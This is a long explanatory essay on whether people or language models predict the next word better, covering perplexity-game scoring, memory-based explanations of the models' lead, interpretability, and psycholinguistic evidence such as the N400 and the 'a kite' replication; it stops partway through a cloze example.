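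The participants knew that one of the two tokens was real and that a language model had produced the other, which makes it harder to infer from their answers how likely they found each token. Suppose a player thinks token x has a 0.4 chance of following the prompt and token y a 0.1 chance, and believes the model assigns the same probabilities. Either x is real and the model produced y, with probability proportional to 0.4 × 0.1, or y is real and the model produced x, with probability proportional to 0.1 × 0.4. These are equal, so the player's best answer is 50%, even though the player finds x four times as likely as y to follow the prompt. If everyone reasoned like this, researchers could not estimate the ratio between the tokens' probabilities from the answers.

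Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this by changing the payoff. If p is the probability that a player states for x, the score is

g(x) × log p if x is real, and g(y) × log (1 − p) if y is real

For the player above, the expected score is proportional to

(0.4 × 0.1) × 0.4 × log p + (0.1 × 0.4) × 0.1 × log (1 − p)

Both parts contain 0.4 × 0.1, the product of the model's two probabilities. Dividing by it leaves 0.4 log p + 0.1 log (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. That is odds of four to one, the ratio the researchers wanted. The same cancellation happens whatever the player believes about the model, so the player has no reason to think about the model. The instructions therefore told people to play as if the wrong token had been drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

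This works only if players understand the rule or trust the instructions, and some told the researchers that they found the scoring hard to follow. One reader lost 400 points on a single answer of 30% and thought it was a bug. One of the developers replied that a wrong answer loses many points when the model had given the right token a high probability.

### How good is the estimate of human perplexity?

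In the first version of the paper, people had a higher estimated perplexity than every model tested, including a toy model with two layers. The 2024 revision claims only that people are worse than GPT-2 small at giving calibrated estimates, meaning probabilities that match how often things happen. The finding that people do worse is believable, but several features of the method make the size of the gap hard to estimate.

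The sample covered only 120 positions, 80 of them from eight texts, and surprisal varies a great deal from one token to the next. Still, human perplexity stayed above that of the models when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the participants, so poor players don't explain the result.

The estimator is also biased in people's favour. Occasionally the reference model produces a rival to which it assigns a very low probability but that a person finds plausible. If the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.1 and the rival 0.0001, and the person thinks the rival is half as likely as the right token, the term is 500. A sample of about ten rivals per prompt will usually miss such cases, which makes the average too low and the person's predictions look better than they are. The researchers tested the method on models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 rivals per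 prompt, it underestimated the loss by up to half a bit. The human data had fewer rivals per prompt, so the error there may well be larger.

The list of permitted answers put people at a disadvantage because it had only eleven options: 1%, 99% and the multiples of ten between them. Suppose the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and a rival 0.001. A person who agreed with the model would want to answer that the rival is 500 times less likely. The nearest option is 1%, or odds of 99 to 1, which gives a term of about 5, whereas odds of 500 to 1 would have given 1. A person who cautiously chose 10% would get a term of about 56. If the other nine terms for that position were all 1, choosing 1% would add about 0.5 bits to the person's loss, and choosing 10% would add about 2.7 bits.

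A player can know which token is right and still do badly by failing to distinguish very unlikely from extremely unlikely. The researchers adjusted for the coarse options by also scoring the models with their answers rounded to the same eleven values. They could not adjust for poor calibration, which they consider part of the reason for the high human perplexity. When they rounded the answers more heavily, the models' estimated perplexity rose a lot and the human estimate hardly changed, as one would expect if people's answers contained little fine detail.

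One reader who tried this game scored 747 points on 40 questions, compared with 755 for the 12-layer model and −55 for the two-layer model, and reported losing the most points by confusing 1% with 10%. Another reader scored 175, while the two-layer model scored 921. Scores vary too much over so few questions to be a good guide to anyone's ability.

The human perplexity estimate was also above the range of 7 to 60 per token that the forum post derives from Shannon's guessing game. Later estimates from that game and from betting are higher than Shannon's, which weakens this objection to the human estimate. The accuracy game's result is still more reliable than the perplexity estimate, because naming one token requires no skill with probabilities.

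Roger later wrote that the original results were "slightly overstated", and credited peer review with catching mistakes in the three-week project. Shlegeris and colleagues mainly weakened their claims about the smallest models. Their 2024 abstract names GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and GPT-2-large as models that consistently beat people, while the first version named smaller ones. They acknowledge in the paper that some people might match GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. Roger remained confident that "humans get crushed by the tiniest (base) models people use in practice", and gave a model with 1.6 billion parameters as an example.

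### Is the contest fair?

The comparison uses the task the models were trained on, which most of the human participants had never tried before. One commenter on the forum post contrasted this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. We call AlphaGo superhuman because its opponents had trained for years and were the best of a large population, but nobody has spent years learning to guess tokens.

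Shlegeris and colleagues chose next-token prediction because people and models are usually compared at answering questions or writing code, which is unfair to a model trained only to predict text. To find out how good models are at what they were trained to do, we have to test them on that task, and the advantage they get from training is part of the result. Similarly, a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it doesn't have to read the numbers off a page.

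Another commenter objected that the game doesn't measure human prediction at all. The commenter argued that the brain learns partly by predicting what it will see and hear, so it may contain an excellent word predictor whose output people cannot consciously report. GPT-3 would also fail if it had to play the game through a robot with a camera and a mouse, but that wouldn't show it was bad at prediction. The commenter thought people were probably at least as good at prediction as the models of the time, because people were better at reading, writing and mathematics, the skills that models acquire by learning to predict.

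The recordings from the nine patients support the claim that brains predict words unasked, but they give no sign that these hidden predictions are better than the ones people type. People's other skills are also weak evidence that they predict well. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, much of a model's score depends on details such as which of two equivalent phrasings a writer happened to choose. These hardly matter in life, so a brain could be excellent at working out what a speaker means and never become good at guessing such details. The complaint about the interface is a serious objection to the probability game and a weaker one to the token guessing. It applies much less to the podcast experiment, where people only had to read a story and type a word, and individually still did worse than GPT-2.

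Matthew Barnett raised a different objection, that predicting one token at a time is the wrong test of a language model. Formally, such a model assigns probabilities to whole texts, and Barnett argued that it reaches human level when judges can no longer tell its long texts from real ones. By that standard the models of 2022 were well below human level, because their long texts became incoherent in ways that a human writer's would not. The reply was that this tests writing rather than prediction. A person writing a convincing article needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probability sensibly over all the continuations that other writers might have chosen. The probability that a model gives to a long text is also the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, so a model that outscores people token by token also outscores them on whole texts,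 if the score is the probability given to what people wrote.

Both sides are right about their own question, and their disagreement helps separate two easily confused abilities, predicting text and writing it. GPT-2 small was at least competitive with people at prediction, but it wrote much worse than they did. Anyone who argues that superhuman prediction implies superhuman command of language has to explain that result.

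How much a person could improve with practice is still uncertain. Five hours is very little compared with the years a Go player trains, and one forum commenter guessed that the best trained people would still lose to GPT-3 but might beat GPT-2. The published experiments used models from 2019 to 2021, so they don't measure the current gap. Oh and Linzen (2026) write that the accuracy of large language models' predictions "now far exceeds" that of people's predictions, and they call for new experiments to measure how closely the two align.

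## Why do the models win?

The most developed explanation for the models' lead is that they remember more than people do. Oh and Linzen divide this advantage into long-term memory of what a model learned in training and short-term memory of the passage it is processing. Other explanations focus on the prediction task, which rewards knowledge that readers and writers rarely need.

### Remembering the training text

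Oh and Linzen's main example is the unfinished sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Someone who knows the answer will expect "Tupelo". Many readers never learned it or have forgotten it, so they can expect only a city name. In another example, a passage from the Provo Corpus continues with the name of the astronomer Carrington. Meta's Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the right one. Oh and Linzen compared its predictions with the guesses of 41 people to illustrate how much more factual information a model has than the average reader.

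Oh and Linzen estimate that Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million by the age of twelve. The model's total is 150,000 times as large, and much of its training text, such as Wikipedia, is full of facts. Models also forget less. They can memorise some passages after seeing them only a few times, and researchers have gotten them to reproduce long stretches of training text word for word. Oh and Linzen suspect that models have the same advantage with idioms such as "spill the beans", because they can store far more of them than any one speaker knows, and with famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which few people could recite.

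The scoring rule rewards precise knowledge. A reader who remembers only that Elvis came from the South, and divides their expectations evenly among eight Southern cities, has a surprisal of 3 bits when "Tupelo" appears. A model that gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Training rewards a model only for the exact word, so it learns to concentrate its probability whenever it can. Oh and Linzen think people's expectations are broader and depend more on meaning, which fits the many near misses in the cloze data.

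This account fits recent models better than the small ones that first beat people. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were trained on much less text than Llama 3 and have less room to store it. That was still far more text than any person reads, so long-term memory may well have helped them too, but a model doesn't need 15 trillion words of training text to beat people.

### Remembering the passage

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that processes each token using a weighted average of its records of the earlier ones. This process, called attention, gives more weight to the records that matter for the current prediction. The records don't fade, so a name from thousands of words ago is as available as the last word. This helps because people and things mentioned once in a text are likely to come up again. Oh and Linzen give the example of a Russian novel with a large cast, in which a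 reader may struggle to recall a minor character's name.

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) tested this advantage directly. The researchers took five passages of about 50 to 110 words from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. The 100 participants knew that the text would repeat and saw one word every 400 milliseconds. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and participants predicted the next one. The model was GPT-2 small, which the researchers had adapted to predict whole words, so tokenization gave it no advantage.

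People and GPT-2 had similar accuracy the first time they saw a text. In one 65-word passage, they also tended to get the same words right, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single showing. This difference in accuracy is more informative than the low correlations, which are partly due to GPT-2 making so few errors that there was little variation left to correlate.

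Vaidya and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens. Some are induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. When a 65-word passage repeats, that word is always 64 places back, and several heads put much of their attention on that position. This pattern appeared abruptly in the sixth layer and continued in the later ones.

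To make the model's memory more like a human's, the researchers changed the attention in one layer at a time so that it gave more weight to recent words. This extra weight fell with distance according to a power law, as human memory does. They fitted its strength to people's answers on one passage and tested the result on the other four. When they changed the sixth layer, the correlation with people's answers rose by about 0.2 on repeated showings and fell by only about 0.03 on first showings.

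The change also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary stories that did not repeat, raising its perplexity by more than 40%, or about half a bit per word. Changing the ninth layer, which the researchers considered the best compromise, raised it by about 15%, or 0.2 bits. They concluded that some of the model's general skill at prediction comes from superhuman recall. That is plausible, but these increases are only a rough measure of how much. The new preference disrupted uses of attention other than copying, and the rest of the network had no chance to adapt. A model trained from the start with a weaker memory might lose less.

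Short-term memory must also matter more in some experiments than in others. In the podcast experiment, people had access to far less of the earlier story than GPT-2 did. In the perplexity game of Shlegeris and colleagues, the prompts had at most 120 tokens and people could reread them, so forgetting can explain little of their poor results.

### Predicting what a writer can ignore

A predictor, unlike a writer, has to allow for every plausible continuation. Shlegeris and colleagues infer that a model trained to predict uses some of its capacity for clues that don't affect whether a text makes sense. This would help explain why GPT-2 predicts better than people but writes worse.

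One prompt in their experiment, taken from a local newspaper's website, began with "Buy Photo", followed by a caption, the photographer's name and email address, and "Buy Photo" again. A predictor that has learned how the website lays out captions scores well on all of those tokens. But a journalist can write a good article for the paper without knowing the layout, and readers skip over the captions.

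Style works the same way. Suppose a website introduces quotations with "said" nine times out of ten and "says" the rest. A reader who has never noticed this might think the two equally likely, for an average surprisal of 1 bit. A predictor that uses the actual frequencies averages 0.47 bits. The reader understands the quotation just as well, but the predictor gains about half a bit on average each time. Ordinary text is full of such choices.

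### Taking the advantages away

If memory explains the differences between people and models, then weakening a model's memory should make it more like a person. Oh and Linzen review several studies in which it did. Models trained on less text gave probabilities that fitted human reading times better. Some training on biology and physics textbooks improved the fit to readers with expertise in those subjects, but too much made it worse. The fit also improved when researchers let a model see only a few recent words or made its attention favour recent ones, although the evidence on this last change is mixed.

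Forgetting can also matter within a single sentence. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate". Models' probabilities do not predict this slowdown. The mismatch shrank when researchers reduced the influence of very common words, which people are unlikely to remember.

These studies mostly measured how closely models resemble people, not how much better models predict. A model could become more human in its expectations and still beat every human player. Oh and Linzen also call the evidence for their account "observational and preliminary", because most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They propose asking readers which facts they know and then measuring how they read sentences containing those facts. They also propose varying how much text separates two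 mentions of the same thing.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, removes the models' advantage in training data by limiting them to 100 million words. About 40% of those words come from transcripts of speech to children or texts written for them. Oh and Linzen report that such models can learn robust generalisations about language. Models can therefore learn a good deal of how language works without trillions of words, and much of the benefit of the extra text may come from learning rarer facts and phrases.

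It is still unknown whether training on this amount of text would make a model's memory more like a person's. It might, since models learn to copy from earlier in a passage only after considerable training. Comparing a BabyLM model with people on the same unseen text would be a good test of how much the models' lead over people depends on the amount of training text.

### Which causes have to do with comprehension?

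A reader can understand a sentence about Elvis's birthplace without already knowing where he was born. Someone who expected "Memphis" learns from the sentence that it was Tupelo. Background knowledge does help comprehension, because writers leave out what they assume their readers know, and someone who knows nothing about a subject may miss the point of an article about it. But when a model predicts a name correctly, most of the credit it earns is for having stored the fact beforehand, not for understanding the text.

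Verbatim recall has even less to do with comprehension. People try to remember the meaning of what they read and soon forget the wording, so a participant who failed to reproduce a story on its second showing could still have explained what happened in it. The nested sentence about the rat is a harder case, because a reader who loses track of the subject misunderstands the sentence. But a model that has no difficulty at "ate" may have recognised only that a verb should come next, without working out who ate the malt.

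Knowledge of layout and style helps with prediction but hardly at all with comprehension. Calibration is similar, since someone can follow a story perfectly and still be very bad at telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

Other predictions require inference about the situation. Consider "Tom gave Sara his only umbrella and walked home. When the storm broke, the one who got wet was". Both names are in the passage, so a predictor can't choose between them by copying, and no stored fact about Tom or Sara will help. It has to work out who had the umbrella. If models beat people because they were better at this, their lead would be good evidence of comprehension. But none of these studies attributes the lead to better inference, and the incoherence of GPT-2's longer texts suggests that it was worse than people at keeping track of a situation.

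A model could get a higher overall score even if people were far better at predicting the words that require comprehension. Suppose 5% of words depend on following the situation, and people get 90% of these right while a model gets 50%. If people get 26% of the other words right and the model gets 36%, the model wins overall by 37% to 29%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap each cause accounts for. The whole-word check on the accuracy game comes closest, but removing unfamiliar tokens may not be the only reason the gap narrowed there. The filter also removed many rare names, which tokenizers tend to split, and the models' wider knowledge may have helped them on those questions. Shlegeris and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The effects that Vaidya and colleagues measured come from a single model and combine copying with other uses of context.

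### Are superhuman predictors harder to read?

The source of the lead also matters for interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its output. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, conjectured that models become easier to read as they approach human ability, because they acquire clear concepts like our own, and harder to read past that level, as their abstractions grow more alien. He expected the decline to be gradual, with people still able to learn the abstractions but only with more and more effort. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post that Olah called "pretty accurate".

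Shlegeris and colleagues pointed out that language models already outperform humans at the task they are trained on, so by this argument they may already be getting harder to interpret. Whether that follows depends on why they do better. A model that is ahead because it has stored facts about Tupelo and can copy from 64 words back doesn't need concepts alien to humans. Induction heads give a model an ability far beyond ours, but their mechanism can be explained in one sentence.

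Recent studies of single neurons, the units in a network that each output one number, also count against the more pessimistic reading. For years, most researchers thought that single neurons were nearly useless for interpretation because each seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimated that roughly 90% in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because their function has broadened. One that first detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

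Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result using a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron helps produce "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These findings are encouraging for anyone trying to read the stored knowledge behind a model's predictions.

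A model may be hard to read even if each of its neurons makes sense. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If that pattern holds, larger models may be harder to read simply because they need more neurons for each token.

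Other researchers are more doubtful. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks piece by piece. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on immediate safety problems, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

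## Do people understand language by predicting it?

Much of the models' lead comes from knowledge and memory that a reader can do without. But many psychologists think that human comprehension depends on prediction. If they are right, a system that predicts text well is doing part of what people do when they understand it.

Supporters of predictive processing hold that readers and listeners use the preceding words and their knowledge of the world to prepare for what is likely to come next. When an expected word arrives, they have already done some of the processing, so they can understand it faster. Oh and Linzen suggest that this is why people can understand language so quickly.

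For decades most researchers rejected the idea that people understand language by predicting it. A sentence can continue in so many ways that guessing the next word seemed less efficient than waiting a fraction of a second for it. In *Prediction in reading*, Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) date the change of opinion to the late 1990s. Researchers had by then begun to accept that people use context very early in processing a word, and that they can often anticipate something about a word even when they could not have guessed the word itself.

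### Evidence from eye movements and brain responses

In 1999 Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide published one of the most influential demonstrations of prediction. Participants looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and several other objects while listening to a sentence. Those who heard "The boy will eat the cake" looked towards the cake before the word "cake", and sooner than those who heard "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only edible thing in the picture, so the verb "eat" was enough to single it out.

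Sceptics point out that the picture greatly helped participants predict the word, since choosing among a few visible objects is easier than anticipating a word out of the whole language. Rommers and colleagues partly answered this in 2013 with a sentence about Neil Armstrong setting foot on the moon. The picture contained no moon, but participants looked at a round object before they heard the word "moon", so they seem to have expected something moon-shaped.

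Other evidence comes from the N400, a brain response that electrodes on the scalp record as a dip in voltage, peaking about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported it in 1980, using sentences with absurd endings such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". A suitable last word in unusually large print did not produce an N400, so not every kind of surprise causes the response.

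A word doesn't have to be absurd to produce an N400, either. Kutas and Hillyard (1984), in *Brain potentials during reading reflect word expectancy and semantic association*, compared sentence endings that differed in how often people supplied them in a cloze task. The more often people supplied a word, the smaller its N400, with a correlation of about −0.9. Readers also skip predictable words more often and look at them for less time.

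These measurements have an important weakness as evidence for prediction, because they come after the word has appeared. A predictable word usually also makes good sense in its sentence. A reader who expected nothing might still combine it easily with the earlier words, which would also make the N400 small. A later analysis of data from 334 readers found separate but overlapping effects of a word's predictability and its plausibility, so the N400 probably reflects both. To show that readers expected a word, researchers need evidence from before it appears.

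### The kite experiment

In 2005, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas found a way to get this evidence using the English rule that "a" becomes "an" before a vowel sound. Participants read sentences one word at a time. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and ended with either "a kite" or "an airplane". In a separate cloze task, 86% of people had continued this fragment with "a", and 89% had continued it with "kite" once the "a" was included.

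"A" and "an" mean the same thing, so readers should find "an" harder only if they already expect a word that begins with a consonant. DeLong and colleagues found that less probable articles produced larger N400s. They concluded that readers had prepared for the noun, including its first sound, and that each possible word was active in proportion to its probability. If they are right, the brain does something quite like next-token prediction.

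*Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) reports an attempt to repeat the original study, which had 766 citations by then. The original evidence was weaker than readers might expect from such a widely cited paper. Thirty-two people had each read 80 sentences, which gives 2,560 measurements, but the main analysis reduced these to ten averages, one for each range of cloze probability. The lowest range contained 37.5% of the data and the highest about 4%, yet the analysis gave both averages equal weight. At one central electrode the correlation was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92, so the true relation could have been anything from negligible to very strong.

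The replication, with 334 readers across nine laboratories, reproduced the effect on nouns. Going from a cloze probability of 0% to 100% changed the response by 2.22 microvolts (confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69). For articles, the change was only 0.29 microvolts, and the confidence interval included zero (−0.08 to 0.67). Nieuwland and colleagues estimated the effect in the original experiment at roughly 1.25 microvolts.

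Some of the 0.29-microvolt difference was probably noise. A difference of 0.16 microvolts was already present just before the article appeared, when the two versions of each sentence were still identical. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.14 microvolts. In a control experiment, the readers' brains responded clearly to errors such as "an kite", so they did know the rule about "a" and "an".

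DeLong and colleagues replied that the new experiment was not an exact copy of theirs. They had included extra sentences of other kinds, which the replication lacked, and had corrected for earlier brain activity in a way their paper did not mention. Nieuwland and colleagues tried that correction and still found no significant effect. They also argued that leaving out the extra sentences should, if anything, have encouraged prediction, because every sentence then contained an article followed by a noun.

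Yan and colleagues objected on more theoretical grounds. They argued that the response should follow the logarithm of cloze probability rather than the probability itself, and one of their reanalyses of the replication data found a small, significant effect (p = 0.015). Nieuwland and colleagues answered that such data can be analyzed in many ways, but their own estimates also suggest that an effect above zero is more likely than not. The original team later pooled its data with two follow-up experiments, and Wong and colleagues list that work as evidence on the other side. Since then the dispute has mostly been about whether an effect this small matters. An effect that is barely detectable in data from hundreds of readers is poor support for the claim that readers routinely prepare for the sounds of coming words.

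The readers may still have been expecting a kite after they saw "an", because the sentence could continue with "an old kite". In large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about 33% of the time. Languages with grammatical gender allow a better test, since the Spanish article "el" rules out most feminine nouns, whatever adjectives come in between. Experiments in Spanish and Dutch have found responses to articles that didn't match the expected noun's gender, but the responses vary in kind and have appeared only where the noun was very predictable.

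### Brain activity before the word

The podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues now looks like much weaker evidence of prediction than it once did. The researchers could estimate patients' brain activity from a word that the patients had not yet heard, which seemed to show prediction more directly. But *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same result can appear where no prediction is possible.

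Neighbouring words carry information about each other. Suppose a listener is hearing "Sherlock" and the next word will be "Holmes". The listener's brain activity reflects "Sherlock". A researcher who knows that "Holmes" comes next can estimate this activity quite well, because the word before "Holmes" is so often "Sherlock". A statistical model can therefore appear to detect "Holmes" in the brain activity before the listener hears it, even though the listener may not have thought of the word.

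Schönmann and colleagues first repeated the finding with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people listening to stories. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the stories. A sound recording cannot predict words, but the coming word still helped to estimate the sound that preceded it. In natural speech, including the podcast Goldstein and colleagues had used, it helped more when the coming word was predictable, which had been the other supposed sign of prediction. This pattern did not appear in one dataset with less natural speech.

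Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tried to remove it, for example by leaving out word pairs that occurred more than once. Schönmann and colleagues applied this correction to the sound recordings, and the effect remained. It also remained when they removed from each word's numerical description everything a linear model could predict from the preceding word. These corrections therefore cannot guarantee that any remaining effect is prediction.

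The same explanation may cover the finding that brain activity before a word reflected GPT-2's wrong guess. GPT-2 is designed to guess a word that the preceding text suggests, so its guess should be closely related to the words the patient has just heard. Schönmann and colleagues have shown that this method cannot distinguish a brain that predicts from one that only registers what it has heard, which leaves open whether the brain predicts. In *Language Models*, Antonello comments on their work and calls for experiments that test causes instead of correlations. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* similarly cautions that even if surprisal matches reading or brain data, this does not prove that the brain makes predictions from the statistics of language.

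### Exact words and kinds of meaning

There is stronger evidence that people expect a certain kind of word than that they expect a specific one. After "The boy will eat the", a listener can expect a food without expecting "cake". Wong and colleagues give the example of the kite sentence, where few readers would guess the word "fly" before reaching it, but most could tell that a verb was coming.

Federmeier and Kutas (1999) tested expectations about meaning. In one item, Justin put a second house on Park Place, and the next sentence, "He and his sister often spent hours playing", ended with "monopoly", "chess" or "baseball". "Monopoly" was the expected word, and the other two were equally implausible. But "chess", another board game, produced a smaller N400 than "baseball". Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*,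 describe this type of result as highly reliable. A context that strongly suggests one word also makes related words easier to process, even when they don't fit.

Another experiment detected such expectations before the word appeared. According to *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*, Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read sentences that led them to expect either something animate or something inanimate. Activity before the expected word was more similar between pairs of sentences that led people to expect something animate than between pairs that led them to expect something inanimate.

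People sometimes seem to anticipate a particular word. Copeland and Payne describe experiments in which a sentence strongly suggested one ending but finished with another. When the expected word appeared in a later sentence, the N400 to it was reduced, as if the reader had already read it, though somewhat less than for words that had really appeared. This is good evidence that readers had activated the word or its meaning, but it comes from sentences written to make one ending nearly inevitable. In a wider review, *Prediction during language comprehension*, Ryskin and Nieuwland (2023) conclude that people use many kinds of context to predict many aspects of what is coming, and that little is known about how they do it.

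A correct general expectation does little to improve a next-word score. A reader who is sure that some food is coming can still have high surprisal at "cake", just like the reader who knew only that Elvis came from the South.

### Is prediction necessary?

Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued in 2016 that prediction often helps comprehension but isn't necessary for it. They cited, among other evidence, people who seem to understand without predicting. In one of their experiments, two-year-olds looked at pictures while hearing sentences such as "The boy eats the big cake". Children who could say many words looked at the cake before hearing it named, as adults do. Those who could say few words didn't, but they still understood all the sentences.

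Mishra and colleagues found something similar in adults. People who read well looked at the right object about a second earlier than people with little literacy, who began to look only as they heard the word itself. The less literate listeners were evidently able and willing to move their eyes in response to speech, but they didn't do it in advance.

Prediction can also disappear when similar listeners have less time. Huettig and Guerra asked Dutch speakers to look at one of four pictured objects, such as a piano. The gender of the article before the noun was enough to identify the object. Listeners who had four seconds to look at the pictures beforehand used this clue at both slow and normal speaking rates. With only one second, listeners used it only when the speech was slow. People easily follow such simple instructions at normal speed, so they probably don't need the prediction to understand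 them.

Huettig and Mani also cited weaker evidence, an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which native English speakers responded to an unexpected "a" or "an" but second-language speakers did not. Two attempts to repeat the result for native speakers failed. If native speakers don't reliably show the effect, we can't conclude much from its absence in second-language speakers.

Those who consider prediction central can reply that all these people were predicting, but too weakly or too slowly to affect their eye movements. A listener with less experience of a language may be less confident about what comes next and so wait before looking. This is possible, and it is how graded expectations would behave. But Huettig and Mani answered that if a prediction need not have any observable effect, no experiment could count against the theory.

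Another argument that prediction is central comes from learning. In some models of how children acquire language, the child predicts the next word, compares it with the one they hear and adjusts. Training a language model works the same way. But children can also learn which words tend to come before a given word. In German, knowing the noun helps a great deal in working out whether "der", "die" or "das" came before it, while knowing the article helps little in predicting the noun. Infants do pick up regularities in this backward direction. And even if children needed prediction to learn a language, adults might not need it to understand one.

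The most ambitious version of the theory, predictive coding, is a proposal about the whole brain. It holds that higher levels of the brain constantly send down predictions of what the lower levels are about to receive, and the lower levels send back only the difference between the prediction and the actual input, called the prediction error. Video compression saves data in a similar way, by storing only what changes from one frame to the next. On this account, the N400 is the prediction error when a word's meaning differs from what the reader expected. A computer model built on this principle has reproduced many N400 findings, including the smaller response to words related to the expected one.

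"Prediction" has a broader meaning in predictive coding than in a guessing game. The brain may be "predicting" the letters of a word that the eye is already looking at. People could recognise words this way without usually anticipating the next one, so even conclusive evidence for predictive coding wouldn't show that comprehension depends on next-word prediction.

By 2026 few psychologists doubted that people predict language at least some of the time. Copeland and Payne write that the field has largely moved on to asking when, why and how people do it, although whether prediction is obligatory remains an open question. They consider predictive coding useful but probably not the only core mechanism of language processing. Wong and colleagues call prediction important but flexible. According to *Prediction in Language Processing (2025)*, anticipation can affect how quickly people process language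 and how they learn from surprises.

Huettig and Mani's position seems to fit these results best. Much of the clearest evidence for prediction comes from sentences with one obvious continuation, often presented slowly. In the kite replication, words appeared at two per second, well below normal reading speed. People understand ordinary prose even though they can rarely guess the next word so confidently.

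### Where prediction and comprehension come apart

The sentence "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class" is easy to understand, though "glasses" is hard to predict. Brothers and Kuperberg tested key words like this one in a cloze task, using what Nair and Oh report were 216 sets of sentences. Only about 1% of people guessed the key word in sentences like the one above, compared with about 91% in more predictable versions, such as the one beginning "Her vision is terrible". Readers may take a little longer over "glasses" in the less predictable version, but they understand it equally well.

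Readers of the harder version clearly didn't need to predict the word to understand it, though they may still have expected something a person can wear.

Conversely, a word can fit the reader's expectations but make the sentence false. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people simple statements, some containing "not", and asked whether they were true. If the N400 reflected an understanding of the whole sentence, adding "not" should have reversed the effect, since it turns a true statement into a false one. It did not, as the table illustrates.

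| Sentence | True or false | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | Larger |

The response depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, not on whether the statement was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first process the idea that a sparrow is a vehicle and only afterwards process its denial. The sentences were odd, since people hardly ever have a reason to say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. Listeners might take "not" into account sooner in a conversation where the denial had a point. But the experiment shows that a small N400 doesn't guarantee that a reader has understood the sentence.

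Reversing who did what to whom can have a similar effect. "The policeman that the thief had arrested" is much stranger than "the thief that the policeman had arrested", so one might expect a larger N400 at "arrested". Copeland and Payne report that such reversals do not reliably change the response, and they call them temporary semantic illusions. The illusion is temporary because people usually notice the problem when they have to judge whether the sentence makes sense. Researchers disagree about whether predictive coding can explain this, and the computer model that reproduced many other N400 effects was not tested on it.

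These findings concern the first half-second after a word, but a person in a cloze task has much longer. Someone who had to complete "the policeman that the thief had" could stop to work out who did what to whom, and would probably write "shot" or "escaped from" rather than "arrested". Typed guesses can therefore depend on comprehension in a way that the early brain response does not, because the person understands the fragment before choosing a word.

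### What a prediction score says about a reader

Taylor designed the cloze task to measure the readability of texts, but a teacher can also use it to compare readers. The teacher removes words from a passage, and pupils who restore more of them presumably understand it better. How good a test this is depends on which words are missing. Consider this passage:

Ana put the kettle on. Her brother had written to ___ that he would arrive ___ noon. When he rang the bell, she took the ___ off the stove.

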